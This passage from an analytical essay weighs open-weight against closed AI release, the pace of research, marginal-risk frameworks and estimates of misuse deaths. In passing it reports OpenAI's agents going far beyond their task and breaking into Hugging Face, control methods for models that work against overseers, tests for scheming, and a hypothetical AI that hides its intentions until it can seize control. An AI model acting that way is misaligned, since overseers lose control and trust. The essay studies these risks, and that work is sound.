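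He did describe conditions under which the hope could come true. Different developers would give their systems different goals, and no system or coalition would be strong enough to seize control. The systems would compete to offer people good terms, much as companies compete for customers. But companies compete under a state that enforces the law. Without an equivalent authority, one system's breakthrough could end the balance, and it is unclear how people would fare even while it lasted.

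Naam says he would reconsider his preference for many AIs if he believed that one model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Bostrom was writing about superintelligent systems that might pose that risk. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how dangerous a single system can become, and a person could agree with Naam about today's models and with Bostrom about later ones.

### What restrictions would achieve

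Krikorian gives less weight than supporters of closed development do to a developer's ability to cut off users. He writes that it applies only to the developer's own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. This is overstated, since OpenAI found state-backed hackers among its users and Anthropic banned accounts over possible biological weapons work. His stronger point is that most of the companies publishing the strongest open models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are outside the US government's reach. An American restriction would leave their models available. This shows that a restriction may achieve little, but not that a new release makes anyone safer. It also doesn't justify a developer being the first to release a dangerous capability.

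Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models can leave authorities seeing less of what people do with AI, without a matching fall in risk. If people can't get the models legitimately and have no supervised alternative, he expects some to use them through informal channels and others to turn to providers outside Western regulation. He also expects countries without enough chips to depend more on foreign cloud companies.

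Gomes's evidence is indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Both involve people evading rules, but neither concerns a restriction on open weights. He also cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Keeping weights private therefore doesn't prevent this kind of tampering, though a closed developer can change or withdraw its fine-tuning service afterwards.

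*The Open-Weight Paradox* defends openness only conditionally. Gomes accepts that limiting access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. He wants governments to control AI through the chips that run it, using hardware that can prove what computations it has performed. Large training runs would leave a signed record, and chips that missed a regular check-in would lose some of their abilities. The most capable models would run only on approved installations, which would prevent unauthorised copying. For those models, his proposal looks more like controlled access than open release. Older chips without this hardware would remain in use for years, so the safeguards meant to make openness safer would arrive well after the models.

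### The signatories' interests

In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) thought some of the concern in the July debate was probably genuine, but found that everyone opposing a ban also had a business reason. Companies running open models could become Nvidia's main customers, because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on its chips. Replit, which sells programming tools built on other companies' models, would benefit from cheaper ones, and its president said he would welcome the pressure on prices. OpenAI sells closed models, but Forlini suggests it may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. OpenAI had to work closely with the administration before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

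Mozilla also has an interest, as a maker of open-source software. According to its own research, which Krikorian cites, open models do about a third of the world's AI work and collect about 4% of the money. He calls that gap the prize, and suspects that closed developers' warnings about safety have grown louder as cheap models threaten their income. The same suspicion applies to companies that profit from cheap models. The 235 signatures are good evidence that many businesses want open models to remain legal, but not that those models are safe.

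## The case that the pace of research matters more than openness

A third group thinks that the choice between closed development and open release matters less than how fast the field is moving. Its argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system is unsafe to build or use when its capability lies beyond Carlsmith's safety range, the highest level that existing safety methods can handle.
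2. Developers run their strongest systems themselves, whatever they release to others.
3. Openness changes the pace of research only modestly.
4. So the pace of capability research relative to safety research settles more of the risk than the release regime does.

For loss of control, the claim that systems beyond the reach of safety methods are unsafe is close to a definition, because it means that nobody has a method that can control them. It is also hard to dispute that developers run their own systems, since they have to do so to train and test them, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

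The claim that openness has little effect on speed is easier to doubt. Bostrom thought openness can speed up research by saving researchers from duplicating one another's work, but can also slow it down, because a company that can't keep a discovery to itself earns less from it and may spend less on research. He thought one developer's choice to be more open would probably speed up AI development a little, but he could not tell what a rule forcing openness on everyone would do. However, he was considering small increases in openness at a time when the leading companies already published much of their work, and opening up today's closed companies would be a bigger change.

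### Nobody has the strongest systems under control

Alexander, whose 2015 essay attacked OpenAI's plan to publish its work, returned to the subject in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* and is now neutral. He writes that nobody currently knows how to align AI, so it makes no sense to think that responsible companies have it under control and hobbyists would ruin that. Even if the companies did learn to align their systems, he thinks open weights would add only a limited risk of an AI takeover. He estimates that the closed companies are about six months ahead, and in that time their aligned systems could warn people about the danger and help them prepare. After that, the defenders would still have the stronger systems.

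He also explains what he got wrong in 2015, when he assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a copy could become a leading laboratory. Training turned out to need enormous computing power, and he now says that people can use a downloaded model but not improve on it. This goes too far, since Rakuten built on DeepSeek's weights, but Rakuten is a large company with far more resources than most people who could download a model.

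Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take a much starker view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods to kill everybody, even if a careful company builds it and guards its weights, and they want governments to stop the work by international agreement. If they are right, the outcome is the same whether a company publishes such a system or keeps it closed. However, their view requires that safety research cannot catch up before somebody builds the system, which is a much stronger claim than that it is running behind.

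Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply similar reasoning to countries. In past arms races, a country risked being overtaken by its rival or provoking a war. A race to superintelligence adds a third risk, that the winner loses control of what it has built. The urge to finish first makes this more likely by lowering safety standards.

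### Less time at each level of capability

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that speed itself is dangerous because it leaves less time for safety research. They argue against the view that a country should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of thinking, before its rivals do. If a race makes AI development twice as fast, developers replace each generation of models twice as quickly, so safety researchers have half as long to study each generation and to use it as an assistant. They get less done at each level of capability, so they have less to rely on when the next level arrives. A closed developer in a race has the same shortened schedule as an open one.

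A race also makes the results of safety research less useful. Much of the field tries to measure how dangerous a model is, for instance by testing it for deception or auditing it for hidden goals. A bad result helps only if the developer can respond by stopping. Control methods, which aim to get useful work safely out of a model that may be working against its overseers, have the same limitation. Most researchers admit that these methods work only up to some level of capability, and a developer that cannot stop at that level gains little from knowing where it is.

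Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also raise a serious objection to their own argument, which is that slowing capability research may slow safety research too. Alignment researchers may need the strongest models, because findings about weaker ones may not carry over, and strong models may be able to do alignment research themselves.

Advocates of a slowdown argue that technical research is only part of the work. People also have to keep AI away from those who would use it for mass killing, reach agreements between the United States and China, and avoid gradually handing power to machines under competitive pressure. Legislatures and diplomats do not work faster because the models have improved. This is a good argument for dangers that need political solutions, but it doesn't show how much a slowdown would help technical safety research.

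### The calls of 2026 to slow down

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece 2026). The signatories were asking for the ability to slow down, not for an actual slowdown.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies must improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his reasons were that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had gone far beyond their task in the Hugging Face attack. He warned that within six to twelve months, more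 powerful agents of that kind could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Amodei believed that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, though he was not asking for a halt. He called the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If he was right, safety researchers have plenty to study without a steady supply of stronger models, which partly answers the worry that a slowdown would hold them back too.

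He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with much the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. A company could take part in all of this whether or not it published its weights. However, a limit on everyone's pace would suit companies that are already ahead, including Anthropic.

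Elon Musk's response to Amodei's call for a slowdown shows how easily people can substitute limits on release for a slower pace of research. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk endorsed the call but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not change the pace of research, and the developers would still be running the systems.

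*The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, traced many of the disagreements about pacing to different expectations of how fast capability will advance if nobody intervenes. People who expect slow progress see little reason to slow it further. People also disagree about how much careful work can achieve. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) said that whether a developer loses control of a model depends on how carefully it trains the model, how well it can look inside, and whether it is willing or required to hold the model back. Thezvi's reply, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepted that developers' mistakes can make the risks much worse, but called even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Anyone who agrees would expect conscientious companies in a slightly slower race to still push capability beyond the safe range.

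### A worked example

A little arithmetic makes the argument easier to judge. All the numbers here are illustrations, not measurements. Suppose the strongest system starts at 100 points of capability and existing safety methods can handle 105. The safety range is therefore G = 5 points ahead. Capability research adds c = 15 points a year and safety research adds s = 10, so the distance shrinks by 5 points a year. The developer crosses the safety range after

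G / (c − s) = 5 / 5 = 1 year

when both stand at 115 points.

Now suppose that the developer keeps its models closed and that the best open-weight models match them after a lag L of four months, or a third of a year. On the day the developer crosses, the best public model is where the developer's was four months earlier, at 110 points. It is still 5 points inside the safety range, and it crosses after

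(G + cL) / (c − s) = (5 + 5) / 5 = 2 years

at 125 points. By then the developer is running a system at 130.

If safety research advances at two-thirds the pace of capability research, releasing each new capability four months late gives the public an extra year before the capabilities available to it lead safety research by a given amount. This is because safety research continues during the lag. In general, a lag of L gives the public L × c / (c − s) of extra time, where c is the pace of capability research and s is the slower pace of safety research.

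If the developer publishes its strongest model immediately, the developer and the public both cross after one year. Openness might make up for the lost year by helping safety research more than capability research. To delay the crossing to two years, c − s would have to fall from 5 points a year to 2.5. If capability research gained nothing, safety research would have to rise from 10 points a year to 12.5. If openness also sped up capability research by 10%, to 16.5 points, safety research would have to reach 14, a gain of 40%. If openness achieved this, it would be better than closure, because the developer would also have two years before crossing instead of one.

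The time that closure buys depends heavily on how well safety research is doing:

| Safety research, points a year | Developer crosses after | Public crosses after, with a four-month lag | Time closure buys the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 5 | 6 months | 1 year | 6 months |
| 10 | 1 year | 2 years | 1 year |
| 14 | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 15 | never | never | none needed |

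(The public's date is always twice the developer's only because cL happens to equal G with these numbers.)

If safety research stands still, closure delays the public's exposure by only the four-month lag. If safety research keeps pace with capability research, nobody crosses the danger threshold, whether models are open or closed. Between these extremes, closure delays exposure for the public but not for the developer, and the delay grows longer the better safety research keeps up. People who hope closed weights can make up for weak safety research are therefore relying on closure when it delays exposure least.

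Changing the pace of research moves both dates. If capability research slows by a sixth, from 15 points a year to 12.5, the developer crosses after two years and the public after about three years and eight months. This assumes safety research continues at 10 points a year. If it also slows by a sixth, because safety researchers depend on new models, the developer crosses only about ten weeks later than at the original pace.

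### What the example leaves out

Nobody can put real values into these formulas, because capability and safety have no common scale. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) has the same difficulty. It proposes that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, shown as a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. Far below that line, a red line marks catastrophic risks, with a yellow line before it for early warnings. In the paper's assessment, safety research lags far behind. The graph states the aim clearly, but the angle depends on the units. Doubling the size of a unit of safety would tilt the line without any change in AI.

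The example also uses the same safety range for the public and the developer, although open weights can lose their safeguards. Suppose this lowers the public's range by 5 points. With closed development, the public then crosses the limit after one year instead of two. If the developer publishes its strongest model, the public is at the limit on the first day, so closure still delays this by a year.

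The example also gives only the dates when systems pass the safety range, and doesn't show how much harm follows. A system slightly beyond that range is presumably less dangerous than one far beyond it, and one company running a dangerous system is different from a million people running it.

### Promising both safety and speed

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a fuller model in which danger builds up month by month. He asks whether a regulator can keep two promises at once. The first is a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe, by which he means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The second is a deadline that allows no level of capability to arrive more than a set number of months late, because a rival might otherwise take the lead. The answer depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes,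 which nobody has measured.

In the model, a company divides a growing supply of computing power among its customers, capability research and safety research. The danger at any moment is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−K)

F is the capability of the strongest model, and K is the stock of safety knowledge. The company faces a danger h(F) for as long as it runs a model of that strength, and another danger k(F) when it moves to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers in the same proportion.

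A company that slows down still takes the same steps to stronger models, so slowing down doesn't by itself reduce the total danger from those steps. The company also operates each model for longer, which adds risk. Slowing down is therefore safer only if the extra time produces enough safety knowledge to outweigh the added risk.

Gan takes his main figures from the AI Futures Project, which has published proposals for pacing American AI companies. The project estimates that, at full speed, 18 months would pass between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In its worked example, the chance of catastrophe over those months is 75%. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so Gan allows 12 months of delay. His ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three leading companies.

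Without any safety knowledge, the danger of operating the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so it would have to be halved about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, and the research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, each halving takes just under three months and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. Since 17.2 divided by 30 is 0.57, no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan's fitted value.

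This is only a minimum, since it leaves no computing power for building the models. Gan also describes a policy that would work if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The company does only safety research for the first year, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. At a productivity of 0.69, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the fitted scenario. Customers get no service until month 30 and lose 13% of the value of five years' service. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, a milder version of the policy would reduce that loss to 4.1%.

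If safety research produces nothing, going slowly can raise the chance of catastrophe. Holding capability research to 7.7% of computing power, which uses up the permitted year, raises it by 5.4 percentage points because the company spends longer with each dangerous model. A year's pause at the very beginning would still lower the chance by 4.7 points, because the early model is not very dangerous and the company would then have more computing power to get through the later stages quickly, when operating a model is most dangerous. So a slower pace is not valuable in itself, but it helps when safety research makes good use of the time.

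Gan derives his percentages from other people's judgments and does not offer them as estimates. In surveys he cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk from AI are far lower, at 5 to 10%. He finds that a lower risk would leave his productivity thresholds unchanged as long as the regulator lowered the ceiling in proportion. He assumes that the company obeys the rules, that assessors can measure the monthly danger, and that danger ends with the final model.

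A larger limitation is that Gan's model doesn't include a choice between open and closed weights, so it can't show that pace matters more than openness. It does give good reason to think that the productivity of safety research can determine whether a slowdown succeeds.

### How release affects the pace

If release affects the pace of research, we cannot simply weigh one against the other. Gan's deadline shows one way this could happen, and the reasoning is a form of Bostrom's argument about pausing. Gan's company can delay for a year only because its rival is a year behind. If the company published its weights and the rival needed only four months to catch up, the company would have 22 months for the same 17.2 months of safety work, and the minimum productivity would rise from 0.57 to 0.78 of the fitted value.

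Openness could also change the average speed of research, and even a small change can matter a great deal. In the worked example, if openness speeds up capability research by 10% but doesn't speed up safety research, the developer crosses the safety range a little under three months sooner. If safety research had instead been nearly keeping up, at 14 points a year to capability's 15, the developer would have had five years before crossing, and the same 10% would cut this to two. The premise that openness barely changes the pace is therefore least reassuring when safety research is nearly keeping up.

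The pace of research also affects openness. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that racing companies have a reason to hide their research ideas from competitors, which makes it harder for the public to see what they are doing and hold them to account. The two researchers also think that current security cannot keep a well-resourced state from stealing a model, so secrecy may not preserve a closed developer's lead, and its work may help a rival advance.

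These connections weaken the general claim that pace matters more than release, but a narrower claim still holds. If capability research outpaces safety research under a release policy, that policy cannot keep the developer's own systems within the safety range indefinitely.

### Misuse of an obedient model

An AI system that does exactly what its user wants can still cause a disaster, because some users want to cause one. Better methods for making models obey would not prevent this, and might give criminals a more reliable tool. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list the misuse of a perfectly aligned AGI as a separate catastrophic risk, and note that evidence against an AI takeover might make misuse more likely.

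Releasing a model's weights makes a large difference to the risk of misuse. Amodei wrote in his November essay that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them, and somebody with the weights can remove many of those safeguards. Faster safety research would help with open models only if it produced safeguards that survive further training. Keeping a model closed offers no protection if the people who misuse it control the company, or if a government takes over the company and misuses the model.

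Alexander agrees that misuse is the more troubling risk of open weights. He remains neutral because he thinks societies hate to prepare for a threat but react strongly once it has hurt somebody. He therefore thinks campaigners should save their efforts for dangers where waiting for the first disaster would be too late. He counts an AI takeover among these, since a clever system would hide its intentions until it could win. He excludes hacking because he thinks governments would ban open weights long before hackers brought down the internet. Bioterrorism worries him more, but he expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and he thinks a small attack would be enough to make governments act.

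This is a thoughtful reason not to campaign for a ban now, but it doesn't show that open weights are harmless. A ban after an attack would stop only the next, more dangerous model, which is enough if the first attack is small and the models already released can't do much worse. Astral Codex Ten also acknowledges that biological attacks are rare and AI is advancing fast, so there might not be one in the short time between a slight increase in danger and an enormous one. Slower progress would lengthen that time and give governments a better chance of getting the warning they need.

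### Who can change the pace

Pace may be harder to change than release, even if it matters more. A company can decide on its own to keep its weights private, but if it slows down alone, its competitors may carry on, and the pace of the field will hardly change.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put this in a table of payoffs for two countries. If neither races, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Supporters of racing would give each country 2 if both race, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower this to 1 because of the dangers. Racing still looks better than holding back alone, since 1 is more than 0. Even if a country were certain that its rival would race, they are unsure whether it should race too, partly because human extinction could be much worse than losing to the other side. Their main answer to the case for racing is that a country can influence its rival's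 choice through cooperation or deterrence.

Slowing down also harms people who would have benefited from AI sooner. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. Bostrom argued that because almost 1% of people die each year, anyone who cares mainly about people now alive has a reason to want advanced AI earlier, provided it is safe enough to help them.

Whether a slowdown is realistic depends partly on whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. They want the United States to improve AI safety, both on its own and with others, and to avoid provoking a race that China may not have started.

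## The case for deciding release model by model

Developers have to decide what to do with each model they finish, even while people argue about the pace of research. Some people think no general rule can settle this, because neither open release nor closed development is safer for every model. A weak model gives a criminal little that a search engine doesn't, so publishing it adds almost no risk and lets researchers and small companies build on it. Publishing a model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon would be much more dangerous. The decision also depends on which models people can already download.

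People with very different expectations about AI hold this view. Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. He told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that endlessly publishing ever more powerful systems could make the world unstable. But he also wanted developers to open-source every model that doesn't carry such risks.

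### Marginal risk

People who decide model by model usually compare the world in which a developer publishes a model with the world in which it doesn't:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this comparison into a method. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises its six steps. The analyst specifies a threat, then assesses how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work against it. The analyst then presents evidence of what the release would add to the threat, considers how hard that addition would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

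The added risk can differ greatly between threats. Email filters catch phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them, so a model that writes excellent phishing emails may add little risk. Fine-tuning an image model to make sexual pictures of a particular person creates a new risk.

The measured risk of a release also depends on the baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack would be 1% without AI, 1.5% with the models people can already download, and 1.6% if a new open model were added. The new model adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk from existing models, but the total increase over a world without AI is 0.6 points. Alaga and Chen, in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

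A monitored service's safeguards would sometimes fail too, so a developer choosing between the service and open release needs to compare the risks of both. If the chance of an attack would be 1.54% with the service and 1.6% with open release, open release adds only 0.06 percentage points.

OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so publishing one more seemed to add little risk. But the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, and comparing models with each other doesn't establish whether that level is acceptable.

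### How small increases add up

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues describe the main weakness of this approach. Successive releases can add up to a substantial increase in total risk, even if the increase from each one looks acceptable. Suppose a rule lets developers publish any model that raises the existing risk by no more than a tenth. If the risk starts at 1% and every release uses the full allowance, then after n releases it is

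1% × 1.1ⁿ

If a rule lets each release be up to 10% riskier than the last, a risk that starts at 1% can reach 2.6% after ten releases and 6.7% after twenty without anyone breaking the rule. A fixed ceiling of 2% would have ruled out the eighth release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth of this kind, and says developers must not justify an open release by comparing it with their previous one.

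The obvious remedy is to set a tolerable level of risk before measuring any increases, as the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) advised. Developers have been slow to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company it assessed a score below 25% for defining its risk tolerance in terms outsiders could verify.

By contrast, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks indicated that they considered competitors' models when judging risk. Anthropic and OpenAI said they might relax their safeguards if another developer released a similarly capable model with weaker ones, since keeping their own would then do little to reduce the total risk. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the other developer.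 Anthropic said it would ask the US government to intervene.

Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is a sensible measure in general, but they doubt that companies can apply it to one another. A company can't easily verify what a competitor's model can do or how well its safeguards work. Some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users, so a second careless company makes them worse. People can also combine two models to do something neither could do alone. If several companies have the same clause, one careless release could lead them all to relax at once. In an industry such as aviation, a rival's worse safety record would be a weak reason to loosen the rules for everyone else.

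A reader replying to *Marginal risk is BS*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of doing something disastrous. The chance that at least one of them does is 99.2%, and if one of them dropped out, it would still be 96%. Each developer could therefore truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points to the risk, even though together they make disaster almost certain.

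Total risk doesn't have to keep rising. For example, if companies that make synthetic DNA check their orders more carefully, they reduce the danger from models already in circulation as well as new ones. A rule based on marginal risk is safer when defences are improving at least as fast as models.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt weighed the costs and benefits of publishing the weights of models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was writing shortly after Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had this ability.

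His answer was about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world in which all such models were closed and had good safeguards. An expected number is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. In most years the models might cause few deaths or none, and a rare pandemic would account for most of the total. Greenblatt put the deaths from COVID-19 at around 30 million, and thought open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. At 0.1 points, the sum is

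0.001 × 30 million = 30,000 deaths a year

Reaching 100,000 would require an added chance of about 0.33 points, or some pandemics much worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt does expect rare, very large disasters to contribute heavily. He also worries that one widely reported attack could inspire others, as happens with mass shootings.

He valued each life at between $1 million and $10 million, which puts the loss at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights would cover this loss. If nothing else were at stake, he would consider release harmful.

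However, Greenblatt thinks the later danger is much larger. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of all people, through a takeover or in other ways. He expects open weights to reduce this danger by helping safety researchers outside the companies and by making the public more aware of what AI can do, though outsiders could also use the weights for capability research. He thinks the reduction in later risks probably outweighs the near-term deaths.

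Greenblatt doesn't calculate how large that reduction would have to be, but his figures allow a rough estimate. A fifth of the world's population is about 1.6 billion people, so a year of release would make up for 100,000 deaths if it prevented one in 16,000 of those later deaths. If someone instead expects AI to kill 8 million people, release would have to prevent one in 80 of those deaths. His conclusion depends heavily on how likely he thinks a takeover is, and a person who thinks one very unlikely has much more reason to oppose release at this level.

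Even so, Greenblatt doesn't campaign for release, which he calls "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He thinks a company that published such a model would be acting aggressively, unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had decided to release it. He also doesn't want people who fear a takeover to campaign against release, because they would be starting a damaging fight with supporters of open models over something that probably reduces the risk they care about most. He would rather they pressed companies to keep their safety promises and be honest about the dangers. He wants developers of open models to test them carefully, remove virology from the training data and support better screening of DNA orders.

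He expects release to become harmful once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. He is less confident that it would become harmful once models can significantly speed up research into new biological weapons. He would also object to a release that revealed important technical advances to competitors. The case for release would be much weaker if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

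Very little of this is based on measurement. Greenblatt could cite a public test on which several models had outscored expert virologists, but a model that can answer questions about viruses can't necessarily help a novice make one. He relies on his own judgement for the number of capable terrorists, their chance of success and the value of outside safety research. He calls the death estimate quite uncertain, though he believes experts in the field would give a similar one.

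One reader thought the 0.1% estimate was too low. Another argued that it was too high because terrorists rarely try to do as much damage as possible. Many cheap and devastating plots are already public, and hardly anyone attempts them. Separately, Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that biological attacks are extremely rare even though the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year. Greenblatt agreed that the small number of would-be bioterrorists reduces the risk substantially, but he thought a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify his probabilities, which are also low.

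Another reader calculated that epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year between 1900 and 2023. At today's population, that is about 2.4 million deaths a year, so Greenblatt's figure would add about 4% to that total.

In the most damaging reply, a reader found little evidence that safety researchers had used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models, and said they mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, releasing the largest models would lead to deaths without doing much for safety, and developers could preserve most of the benefit to research by releasing only small models, which would become dangerous later than large ones. Someone answered that researchers do use fairly large models and would use them more as the tools improved.

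When OpenAI published gpt-oss two months later, Greenblatt guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths in expectation but save more people in the long run. He said that number would be higher if other developers were always at least as careful as OpenAI.

### Release decisions in practice

The American company Thinking Machines published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how it decided to release them. Its staff tested the models' knowledge of hacking and weapons of mass destruction, and whether the models could apply it in realistic settings. They also tried harmful requests paired with similar but harmless ones, using text, images and audio in 17 languages.

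Four outside organisations had early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI examined weapons and hacking, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned copies of both models to obey harmful requests and repeated the tests for dangerous capabilities. The altered copies gave no more help than existing open models.

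Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company used marginal risk carefully and also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. But the baseline was other open models, so the finding doesn't show that the total risk was acceptable. The company gives its conclusions without test scores, though it names the outside testers, which makes its account easier to check.

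For stronger models, Thinking Machines suggests widening access in stages. A developer could begin by giving access to selected defenders, then let vetted users fine-tune the model on its own servers, give safety researchers deeper access, and open a monitored service to the public before deciding whether to release the weights. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this approach because it sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker. It admits it has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next.

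In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose tiers of access in which a model might stay permanently. They would leave most models open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, an environment that gives no access to the weights. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

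Supporters of deciding model by model want government AI safety institutes to help set the thresholds for release, because developers' judgements conflict. In 2025 Anthropic put extra protections on Opus 4 because of the risk that it could help people make weapons, while DeepSeek freely published an updated R1 that did better on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the ability to help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but nobody had given both models the same test to find out.

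In November 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai and Concordia AI, an organisation working on AI safety and governance, published the most detailed of these schemes. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort models into three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after harmful modification | Publishes the weights, with documentation and some follow-up |
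| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Releases in stages, or limits access to vetted users or a hosted service |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones release |

The developer assigns a model to a zone by considering where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could withstand the harm. A model could therefore move from the red zone one year to the yellow zone the next because defences had improved, even if its abilities hadn't changed. An open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, since its developer can't monitor or withdraw it. Developers also have to judge an open model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do with further training.

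Tse and colleagues use marginal risk mainly to decide how much testing a model needs. Models that exceed the best closed ones get the most testing, including outside audits, and models well below the frontier get a lighter check. Developers would also periodically review whether the accumulated risk of all releases had changed the threshold, which addresses the problem of small increases in risk, at least in principle.

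The scheme still leaves a lot to the developer, who must make an overall judgement about the zones without numerical boundaries between them. Tse and colleagues present Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, but Z.ai helped write the framework, so this assessment is not independent. The model also went on to do nearly as well as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's hacking test. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the risks of openness because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That agrees with the view that publishing weights matters more for misuse than for loss of control.

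### Who has to prove what

All these schemes need a rule for cases where the evidence is unclear. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that doubt should not count against release. The newest models are always the least understood, so requiring proof of safety would keep open models permanently behind closed ones. Everybody would then have to rent the best AI from a few companies, without being able to inspect or adapt it.

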